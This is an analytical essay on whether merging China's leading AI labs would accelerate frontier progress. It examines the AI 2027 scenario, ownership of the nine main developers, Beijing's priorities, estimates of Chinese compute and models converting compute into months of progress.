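# Whether consolidating Chinese AI labs would speed or slow frontier progress

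## Chinese AI labs and the forms consolidation could take

Nine or so Chinese companies train general-purpose AI models near the best existing level, and they compete for chips, researchers and customers. Some forecasters expect the Chinese government to consolidate the industry by bringing several developers' chips, staff or decisions under one authority. It isn't clear whether this would speed or slow Chinese progress, because a merged lab would have more computing power than any of its parts, but fewer people would be choosing what to try.

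*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years, contains an influential version of the forecast. In it, China is short of computing power and falling behind, and in 2026 it starts sending most of its new AI chips to one giant data centre. In the longer text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the General Secretary orders AI companies to share information in mid-2026. At first they share only ideas, but by the end of the year they also share trained models and divide up the work, so that one site trains a new model while another runs research experiments. Within about a year, the best researchers have merged into a collective under "DeepCent", a fictional company that stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies.

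The AI Futures Project explains the reasoning behind its scenario in *Why America Wins*. It argues that the computing power within a single project is what matters, and both countries currently split theirs among rival companies. China has far fewer chips than the United States, but if it gathered nearly all of them into one project while American firms stayed apart, that project would be only modestly behind the leading American one. The group lists this rapid gathering among its "conservative assumptions", meaning ones generous to China, because it was answering readers who thought the scenario underrated China. Consolidation therefore entered the forecast largely as a concession to those readers. The essay offers no evidence that Chinese politics is heading that way, and it makes no allowance for disruption from merging. It does warn that many researchers would quit if a government shut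 them away on a secure base, which is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which China moves its researchers into secure living quarters.

### What a lab runs on

Compute means processing power. A lab uses part of it for training, in which software adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the model gives good answers. Before a big training run, the lab also uses compute for experiments, which are smaller runs that test whether an idea is worth using. A company with customers also needs chips to serve them, which leaves fewer for research.

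Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and better methods can raise it without more chips. One method is to use only part of a model at a time. Alibaba's newest model, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 71 billion of them, about 3%, for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. Another method is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alibaba's use of quantization can halve the memory a model needs without reducing its performance.

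Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a lab with half its rival's chips and twice its efficiency has the same effective compute. A merger would directly pool the labs' chips. Its effect on efficiency is much harder to predict, because it depends on how well people find new methods inside a larger organisation.

Chips are scarce in China partly because the United States and its allies have restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since 2022. According to Brookings, Washington later relaxed these controls for one Nvidia chip, the H200, but the Chinese government then restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers. Chinese firms can also get around the controls by renting chips abroad, which American officials moved to limit in November 2026. Trivium China reports that companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any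 data centre in the world that gives Chinese firms more than 12 million units of "Total Processing Performance". By Nvidia's published figures, that is roughly 750 H100 chips, a small cluster for frontier training.

Finished models are easier to share than chips. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and build on them. Labs can also learn from a rival's model through distillation, training their own model on its outputs. Neither method reveals the failed experiments behind a model, which a merged lab would know about. The most advanced models may also be becoming less open. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, noted that Alibaba had released earlier flagships openly. It now promises open weights only for the smaller Qwen4 models. If other labs follow, they will learn less from each other's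 public releases, and any arrangement that makes them share will be more valuable.

### Who builds the models

| Developer | Owner | Source of money | Latest leading model, or model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Listed internet group | Group revenue | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) |
| ByteDance | Private internet group behind TikTok | Group revenue | Seed 2.1 (June 2026) |
| Tencent | Listed internet and games group | Group revenue | Hy4 (November 2026) |
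| DeepSeek | Offshoot of the investment firm High-Flyer | Parent firm, now also outside investors | V4.1-Flash (September 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Independent company | Investors, including Alibaba | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Independent company | Investors, including Alibaba, Tencent and state-led funds | GLM-5.4 (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | Independent company | Outside investors | MiniMax M series |
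| Xiaomi | Listed maker of phones and cars | Group revenue | MiMo series |
| Huawei | Employee-owned electronics group, also a designer of AI chips | Group revenue | Pangu series |

None of the nine is a state-owned enterprise. The big groups spend heavily from their own funds. ByteDance plans to spend up to $70 billion over three years, according to City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant*. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that even with this spending the company would not match the leading American labs before 2029 or 2030, according to a Bloomberg report cited in UDN's *字節跳動拚AI代理賽道 擬推出類似Meta Muse的AI助手*.

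Several of these rivals are already linked by investment. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counted about $1 billion from Alibaba in Moonshot and $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent in Zhipu. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing in October 2026. The investors still compete with the companies they fund. When Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 in November, it published test results in which the model beat Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on every task. The results against Kimi K3.1 Pro were mixed, and no outside tester had confirmed any of Tencent's results, according to The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*.

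The lead among Chinese labs also changes. DeepSeek had the world's attention in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Anyone planning a real merger would have to choose a lead lab, which the scenario avoids by using the fictional DeepCent, and that choice could look wrong six months later. Newcomers also keep arriving. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa described three big names from other parts of the Chinese tech industry that are now building language models from scratch, and compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

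Since 2023, developers have had to file public-facing generative models with Chinese regulators before launch. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these filings, up to November 2025, from a register of models and a register of services that generate text, images, audio or video. Private companies dominated both the development and deployment of models throughout. State-owned firms had become more active but still lagged, with five models on file from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. Public institutions mostly filed narrow tools, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineering, though Shanghai AI Lab builds general-purpose models. Qian also found that local governments were competing to attract AI firms with public money. A city that has paid to build up a local AI firm has reason to resist a merger that would absorb it into a national project.

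The registers list model families and mostly omit updates, so the entire DeepSeek line counts as one entry, the same as CivilGPT. Approval takes two to five months, so the dates are late. Military work, internal company systems and overseas operations don't appear. The filings are still good evidence that Chinese AI is a broad and mostly private business, but they can't be used to rank the labs, and a secret state programme would not appear in them.

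### Four degrees of consolidation

"Consolidation" could mean anything from labs sharing a data centre to DeepSeek ceasing to exist as a company. The four degrees below differ in what changes hands and who controls it.

1. Shared chips. Labs draw on a common pool of compute but keep their owners, staff and models. Only computing time changes hands. Whoever runs the pool decides how much each lab gets, and each lab decides what to do with it.
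2. State ownership stakes with separate management. Shares change hands, perhaps with board seats or a veto attached. The chips and the researchers stay where they are. Managers still run the research, though they now answer to the state as a shareholder.
3. A joint programme with assigned tasks. The companies survive and go on paying their own staff, but a central office decides which lab trains the next model, which prepares data and which tests new methods. Results, data and model weights move between the labs.
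4. One merged lab. Chips, staff, data and weights all pass to a single organisation, and its leadership sets the whole research agenda. The former labs no longer place bets of their own.

A government need not adopt these forms in order. It could buy shares in every lab, pool their chips, or do both. Small versions of the milder forms already exist. State-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, and the city of Beijing adopted measures in 2023 that called for pooling compute across several cloud providers. In *AI 2027*, companies start by exchanging ideas, a looser arrangement than any of the four forms. They are in a joint programme by the end of 2026 and end up close to a merged lab.

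Forecasters see the concentration of chips as the main advantage of a merger. A shared pool can provide at least part of that advantage while letting each lab choose its own research. To be worthwhile, a full merger must therefore offer further benefits, such as better use of the same chips or an end to duplicated work, that outweigh the loss of the labs' independence.

### What Beijing intends

No official plan to merge the labs has come to light as of early December 2026. The nearest thing is the China National Data Group, a new state-owned company whose job is to consolidate national data resources and get regions and industries to share them, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. This could give every lab better training material, but it would not put any lab or its chips under new control.

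Xi Jinping does favor concentrating resources in principle. Visiting a technology park outside Beijing in February 2026, he told entrepreneurs and researchers to make full use of China's ability to gather resources for major undertakings. Enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, relaying the New York Times, also describes a leadership that puts practical applications ahead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The market, meanwhile, has been moving away from consolidation. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*, reported that DeepSeek had hired underwriters for a stock market listing in Shanghai, which would give it new shareholders to satisfy. A quiet channel for exchanging ideas, like the one that begins consolidation in *AI 2027*, could exist without outsiders knowing, but a project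 that took most of the country's new chips would be harder to hide.

Whether the government would want such a project depends partly on whether it is pursuing AGI, which China specialists disagree about. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that it is. He traces the aim to the 2017 national AI plan, which listed general AI models and strong generalisation among its research goals. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute devoted to general AI. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI, and that August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI+" policy with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Many observers take AI+ as proof that Beijing cares about applications instead of AGI. Johnson thinks Beijing has reason to pursue both, because deployment brings in money and legitimacy,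 and frontier research gives the state a capability that foreigners can't withhold. If he is right, the government has a motive for consolidating the labs.

The sceptical case comes from the early-2025 ChinaTalk essay, a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" that ends with the Skeptic ahead. They disagree partly over how to translate 通用人工智能, a phrase the Politburo endorsed in 2023, which can mean either AGI or simply "general-purpose AI". A couple of months later, an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained it in the more modest sense, as systems that can do several kinds of task. The Skeptic also points to state spending. The industry ministry's projects under this heading aimed at data centres with 1,024 AI chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000, and the ministry listed them alongside the metaverse. A Bank of China programme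 worth 1 trillion yuan was to cover robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI models. China's chips were in small and often underused clusters, and nobody was combining them.

Some founders do want AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Brookings treats such statements as the exception among Chinese developers, who it says compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. But a founder's ambition is not state policy, and it gives him no reason to want a merger in which he might lose his company.

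Johnson's evidence shows that frontier models matter to the Chinese state, but it is weaker on AGI specifically. He concedes that Xi's 2018 speech on AI, one of his main pieces of evidence, did not use the term, and much of what he quotes from the AI+ policy concerns software agents, factories and public services. The ChinaTalk essay's account of private money is out of date. It found no big start-up worth more than $3.3 billion, leaving DeepSeek aside as a special case worth perhaps $1–10 billion, but by September 2026 Peng was reporting a valuation for DeepSeek of about $74 billion. The essay's account of government priorities has held up better. In November 2026 China's state planning agency said that practical applications would drive innovation during the 2026–2030 plan, and it put mining, work at height and disaster relief first, as reported in Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026).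 These priorities don't suggest that the government is about to reorganise its AI industry around AGI.

Even if Beijing doesn't believe AGI is close, it might still consolidate the labs because chips are scarce or because it fears what a powerful model could do in the wrong hands. That fear needn't lead to a merger. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* outlines scenarios in which Beijing responds to a dangerous domestic model with stricter licensing, or with controlled sharing of the strongest models, without combining the labs. Without a belief that AGI is close, it is hard to picture consolidation happening as fast as it does in *AI 2027*, where China goes from a first exchange of ideas to a merged collective in about a year. Alibaba and Tencent would have to give up chips that earn them money, and DeepSeek's investors would lose control of a company they had only just bought into. A government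 that wants AI mainly for its factories and hospitals has little reason to force these losses on them.

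## How much computing power a merged lab would have

The best reason to force such losses on the companies would be to get more chips into one project, which is the AI Futures Project's argument for consolidation. It estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had about 15%. But no American company had close to 75%. Google had about 15% and didn't use all of it for AI, OpenAI had 5–10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%.

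The group then supposes that by 2027 China gathers two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world's total, into a national effort, while the leading American company's share grows to 15–20%. The American project would then have only one and a half to two times as much compute as the Chinese one. In the scenario, China can therefore stay within three to six months of the United States through 2028, even though the gap in total compute between the two countries is much larger. The national effort would give DeepSeek's researchers ten times as many chips.

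A tenfold increase makes consolidation look very powerful, but most of it doesn't come from merging anything.

### Joining the labs and diverting their chips

The scenario's numbers come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*. Dean estimates that China used about 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024. This includes nearly everything that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the search company Baidu owned, plus about half of the compute with owners outside China and the United States, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. Dean expects China's total share to be around 13% at the end of 2027.

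In the forecast, China changes how it uses its compute. Its AGI development share, the part of the world's AI compute that it uses to build more general models, rises to 12%, because by then 90% of Chinese compute goes to this work and a single national project controls it.

That combines two changes. Joining the labs puts the chips that already work on AGI under one management. Diversion moves chips to AGI development from other jobs, such as recommending videos or running cloud customers' software. To see how much each contributes, we need to know how much compute Chinese AGI development was using at the start, but the forecast is inconsistent. In one passage, 20% of Chinese compute goes to AGI development, or 3% of the world's compute. In another, the starting values are 40% and 2%, which don't fit together, since 40% of China's 14% share of world compute is 5.6%.

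| China's AGI development share at the start | Basis in the forecast | Gain from joining, for a lab with 1% of world compute | Further gain from diversion, up to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Stated directly | 2 times | 6 times |
| 3% | 20% of China's 14% | 3 times | 4 times |
| 5.6% | 40% of China's 14% | 5.6 times | About 2 times |

The factors in each row multiply to about twelve. If the starting share was 3%, merging every lab in China would give DeepSeek's researchers at most three times their previous compute, and the rest of the increase would come from diversion.

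Companies can divert chips to AGI development without merging. In the same forecast, Google increases the share of its chips used for AGI development from about 30% to 90%, and Meta from 30% to 80%, while both remain independent. ByteDance could do the same, either by choice or under a government order, and stay separate from Alibaba. A merger might make diversion easier, because a company that stops serving its customers normally loses them to a rival, and a merged lab would have fewer rivals. But a government order to every company at once would also deal with that problem.

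The comparison with OpenAI, the American leader, is also inexact. Dean counts all of OpenAI's compute towards its share, including the chips that serve customers, which were about a third of its total in 2024. If the Chinese project spent its whole 12% on development, it would be somewhat closer to OpenAI in development compute than the shares suggest.

### China's compute today

Newer estimates use the H100-equivalent, a unit equal to the processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, close to the 18 million Dean had forecast. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the fullest count for China, adding up the chips that Chinese companies get through every route.

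| Source of chips | H100-equivalents (central estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the world's compute, almost exactly Dean's figure for 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and the smaller Chinese chipmakers. Without these, ChinaTalk's total would be about 6%, so the two counts mostly agree about the chips they both cover.

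China's share of the world's computing power also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts of electrical power, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Its forecast that China will reach 15% by 2031 is in gigawatts, so it doesn't mean China will have 15% of the world's processing performance.

The estimates for smuggled and rented chips are the least reliable parts of the count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged scheme involving Supermicro executives. Its figure for rented chips comes from a simulation that includes an allowance for undiscovered deals. The evidence is consistent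 with a Chinese share of either 10% or 20%.

China's own factories are unlikely to raise that share soon. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much compute as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic may be biased, since it competes with the Chinese labs and wants tighter export controls. But Epoch AI also finds that Huawei is very short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. For the next year or two, a merger would mostly redistribute foreign chips.

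### Which companies have the chips

DeepSeek is a poor stand-in for the best-equipped Chinese lab. If it had 1% of the world's compute when all Chinese AGI development had 3%, it had a third of the Chinese share, which is hard to believe when its rivals included ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

There is no good public count of chips by Chinese company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers, all American. It estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab about 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. We have to estimate Chinese companies' computing power from spending and individual deals.

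ByteDance probably has the most compute of any Chinese lab. It spent 85 billion yuan, or about $12 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion*. Dean expected the big American companies to pay $20,000–23,000 per H100-equivalent that year, and the AI Futures Project thought export controls raised the price of compute by about 60% for Chinese companies. At those prices, ByteDance could have bought roughly 330,000 H100-equivalents. This is a rough estimate at best, and it is too high if ByteDance spent much of the money on the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It is about four times DeepSeek's entire stock in 2024, if DeepSeek had 1% of the world's compute. ByteDance also uses a large Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which is the biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips.

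Less is known about the other big groups. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 37,500 H100-equivalents. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but ChinaTalk puts their combined computing power at only about 70,500 H100-equivalents. Huawei has made far more, about 700,000 H100-equivalents, but it sells chips to other companies, so its output is a poor guide to what its own Pangu team can use.

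The start-ups have little compute by comparison. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in a year than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If the gap in chips were the same, the two companies together would have had less than 120,000 H100-equivalents, around 4% of China's total. A merger meant to pool compute would therefore have to include ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu would mainly bring researchers and methods.

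### What the total leaves out

On paper, a lab with all of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents would have had 60% more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but much less than that total would have been available in practice.

Most of the chips in use serve customers. Another part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates Chinese compute from the work the chips have to do. Chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendations and surveillance need at least 431,000 H100-equivalents. Training and research need about 128,000, or 23% of the total, which is close to the 20% in one of Dean's passages. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025.

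A merged lab could turn some customers away, but those customers help pay for its chips. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that foreign demand for Chinese models had become the labs' main source of growth, because text models earn little at home. Cutting off those customers would give researchers more compute this year but leave less money for chips next year, unless the state made up the difference.

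The demand estimate is also 2.8 million, but it only weakly confirms the supply count because it assumes that just 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. If the true figure were 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. A merger wouldn't put all the unused chips to work, because some are in transit or waiting to be installed. Labs could use the chips that are installed but idle through a shared computing network, without merging.

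More than a third of the total is in other countries, but Chinese labs seem able to use these chips for large-scale training. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres, and Graylin and colleagues found that frontier training in China still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) through offshore partners. ChinaTalk doubts that labs can use the overseas chips this way because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems too pessimistic, since a training run that stays inside one Malaysian data centre doesn't have to exchange data with Beijing at every step.

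The greater danger is that the labs lose access to chips they rent abroad. The Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2026 that renting was legal and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the region's future capacity for five to seven years. But American officials have moved to limit such deals, and a national AI project run by the Chinese state would presumably find it harder to rent chips abroad than a private company. Without any rented chips, the pool would lose many of its best chips and fall to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

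The remaining chips are of many kinds, and we can't simply add them together. An H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip does arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch numbers from its memory and exchange results with other chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains that Huawei's Ascend 910C can move 3.2 terabytes a second from its memory, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B200, so it spends more time waiting for data. Data also travels more slowly between chips than within one, and a cluster of weak chips needs more exchanges between chips to do the same work. The chips in a large training run have to stay synchronized, so slow chips or slow links delay the fast ones, and distance makes the links even slower.

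About half of the compute in China comes from domestic chips. Another 224,000 H100-equivalents are H20s, which are better at running models than at training them. The Nvidia chips in China that suit large training runs, including smuggled ones, total about 670,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's figures. That is less than 40% of what OpenAI was using. Domestic chips can train good models, and Graylin and colleagues report that Zhipu trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. But they also found that adapting models to Chinese chips takes up engineers' time, which the chip count doesn't include.

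The sites are scattered too. In *China's AI compute centers*, Tao (2025) counted more than 30 cities developing their own centres. Putting them under one owner wouldn't combine them into one cluster. Dean makes the same point about OpenAI, which had chips from at least three providers in 2024 but probably couldn't connect them well enough for a training run too large for its main cluster of about 100,000 H100s. Scattered clusters are still useful for experiments and for generating training data, since many of those jobs can run separately.

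Consolidation could help more with chips that China hasn't installed yet. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes part of the difficulty of training on domestic chips to the supply being split among developers. A central authority could send a whole year's output of one Huawei chip model to a single site. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 chips so that they behave more like one computer, would make such a site more useful. *AI 2027* describes a data centre like this. But the government could also build one without merging the labs, either for one favoured lab or for several to use in turn.

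### The net multiplier

The right comparison for a merged lab is the best-equipped lab China would have anyway, which is probably ByteDance. Its share of Chinese compute has to be inferred from spending. Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* reports that the company planned to spend about $23 billion, half of it on AI chips. GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* reports that Chinese cloud providers expected to spend $105 billion in 2026, and ByteDance's plan equals a little over a fifth of that. ByteDance has reportedly raised its budget since then, so its share may be nearer a third.

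If ByteDance has between a fifth and a third of the compute, merging all the labs would give it three to five times as much as it has now. This assumes that the other companies use about the same proportion of their chips for AGI development as ByteDance does, and that every chip they bring is useful. If half of their compute is lost, because it is abroad and becomes unavailable or because it is too weak or too scattered for the work, the gain falls to two to three times. The figure of one half is a judgement, but the deductions above make it a reasonable one. Applying the same loss to the forecast's threefold gain for DeepSeek reduces it to twofold.

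The net multiplier is therefore plausibly about two to three, and at most five. It could be as low as one and a half if the merger also made ByteDance lose the chips it rents. Diverting more Chinese compute to AGI development could raise the multiplier. Increasing the share used for this from 23% to half, as at OpenAI, would roughly double it, and increasing the share to 90% would nearly quadruple it, but ByteDance could make the same change with its own chips without merging.

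## How more computing power turns into faster progress

A merger might plausibly double or triple, roughly, the number of usable chips at the best-equipped Chinese lab, but that wouldn't double or triple the lab's speed. The lab could use the extra chips for a larger training run or for more of the experiments that come before one, and the two uses affect progress differently.

Most spending on research compute currently goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for test runs, synthetic data (training material written by existing models) and models that were never released. These shares are rough because the estimated cost of each final run depends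 on guesses about chip prices and how busy the chips were. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for less of the actual computation than their share of spending suggests.

Larger training runs make better models, but with diminishing returns. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model's score on this index rises by about 6.5 points for each natural-log unit of training compute, so tripling the compute adds about 7 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The next 7 points require another tripling, so a lab that starts with one cluster needs two more for the first gain and another six for the second.

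Experiments help by finding better methods, which make every later training run more productive. Running more experiments also brings diminishing returns because some tests can't start until others have finished, and the easiest improvements tend to come first. Someone also has to think of the tests and interpret the results.

### What a step in compute is worth in months

Effective compute is the physical compute used in a training run multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their annual growth factors multiply too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts annual growth at about 5 times for the training compute of the largest models and 2–6 times for algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times a year.

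Suppose a merger suddenly multiplies a lab's training compute by k. The lab now has the effective compute it would otherwise have reached t years later, where (g × a)^t = k. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

Months gained = 12 ln k / ln(g × a)

| Yearly growth assumed | 2 times the compute | 3 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 5, a = 3 | 3.1 months | 4.9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
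| g = 5, a = 6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| g = 5, a = 10 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| g = 2.6, a = 3 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 13.5 |

In the top row, the two- to threefold gain from a merger is worth three to five months. Even a tenfold gain, which the AI Futures Project imagined for DeepSeek's researchers, is worth only about ten months.

Recent estimates of *a* are mostly higher than 3, so extra chips save less time, because the lab would have reached the same level sooner anyway. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6 times a year, or 9 times if it counts only the most efficient models of their time. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5, for small training runs, to 10. Researchers get most of these figures by subtracting the effect of training compute from the rise in capability, so the figures also include the effects of better data and any errors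 in estimating how much compute a model used. Those errors could be large, since labs have published little about their training compute since 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a full range of 1 to 50. Across that range, tripling a lab's compute could save anywhere from two and a half to eight months.

Slower growth in compute has the opposite effect. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to November 2026, the rate used in the bottom row of the table. Leading labs' compute has been growing faster than that because they have been taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI expects their growth to slow towards the world's rate once that share is large. Each multiple of compute would then correspond to more months than it does today.

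Whichever row is right, the gain happens once, and the merged lab's effective compute then grows at the same yearly rate as before, from a higher starting point. A lab that gained five months in 2027 would still be only five months ahead of its old path in 2029. To keep gaining, it would have to increase its compute or improve its methods faster every year than it would have alone, and pooling existing chips doesn't do that. The benefit would also be delayed, because the lab would first have to train a new model on the pooled chips.

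The formula treats C and A as separate, but they aren't entirely, because some methods work much better in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency in very small runs may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Much of the difference comes from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with scale. A merged lab could therefore get slightly more from its methods than the formula implies. But the 20-fold figure is for runs at least hundreds of millions of times smaller than those behind today's leading models, so doubling or tripling the compute of an already large run should change little.

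### Researchers and experiments

The months formula also takes the growth of A as given, although a merged lab could use its extra chips to find better methods sooner. Economists describe this with a research production function, a formula that relates the inputs of research to its output. The simplest form, known as Cobb-Douglas, has researchers (L) and experiment compute (X) as its inputs:

Research output = L^α × X^(1 − α)

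Here α is labour's elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%. If α is 0.3, doubling the researchers with the same chips multiplies output by about 1.2. Doubling the chips with the same researchers multiplies it by about 1.6, and doubling both doubles it.

A more general form adds the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for missing chips fairly well, perhaps by designing smaller tests. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress. A value of exactly 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas form.

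Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they looked at how far the labs responded by using more compute per employee. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that researchers and chips replace each other easily. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, dividing research compute by the size of a firm's training runs, the estimate was about zero, which means that extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

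The data are too thin to show which is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. In Denain and Wu's later figures, research compute was three to nine times the compute used for final runs. An error of that size wouldn't matter if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it was.

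The choice between the two versions matters a great deal for a merger. Suppose a merged lab has three times as much compute and uses three times as much to train its next model. A test at close to full scale then also takes three times as much compute, so the lab can't run any more of them. If research progress depends on those tests, the lab gets a bigger model but no faster research. It could keep its models at the old size and run three times as many tests, but then it would give up the immediate gain from a larger training run.

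If raw compute is what counts, the lab gets both benefits. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecasting note from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, assumes that compute accounts for 65–88% of the combined contribution of labour and compute to research. Tripling experiment compute would then multiply research output by 2.0–2.6. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency eventually rises roughly in proportion to research effort. Under the assumptions in the top row of the table, the extra research output would add three to four months to the five from the larger training run.

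This extra gain would grow gradually, then level off as new ideas became harder to find. The estimate is probably too high for a Chinese lab, which takes many of its methods from other people's papers and models and would have got some of the new ones that way anyway. A fair range for the extra benefit of tripling experiments is therefore zero to four months, and the evidence doesn't justify a narrower one.

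Work from 2026 hasn't settled how well researchers and chips can substitute for each other. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence inconclusive and suggest asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that a shortage of experiment compute could slow progress but leaves this out of its model. METR uses the Cobb-Douglas form for simplicity, and reports that the AI Futures Project's newer model treats researchers and compute as slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87.

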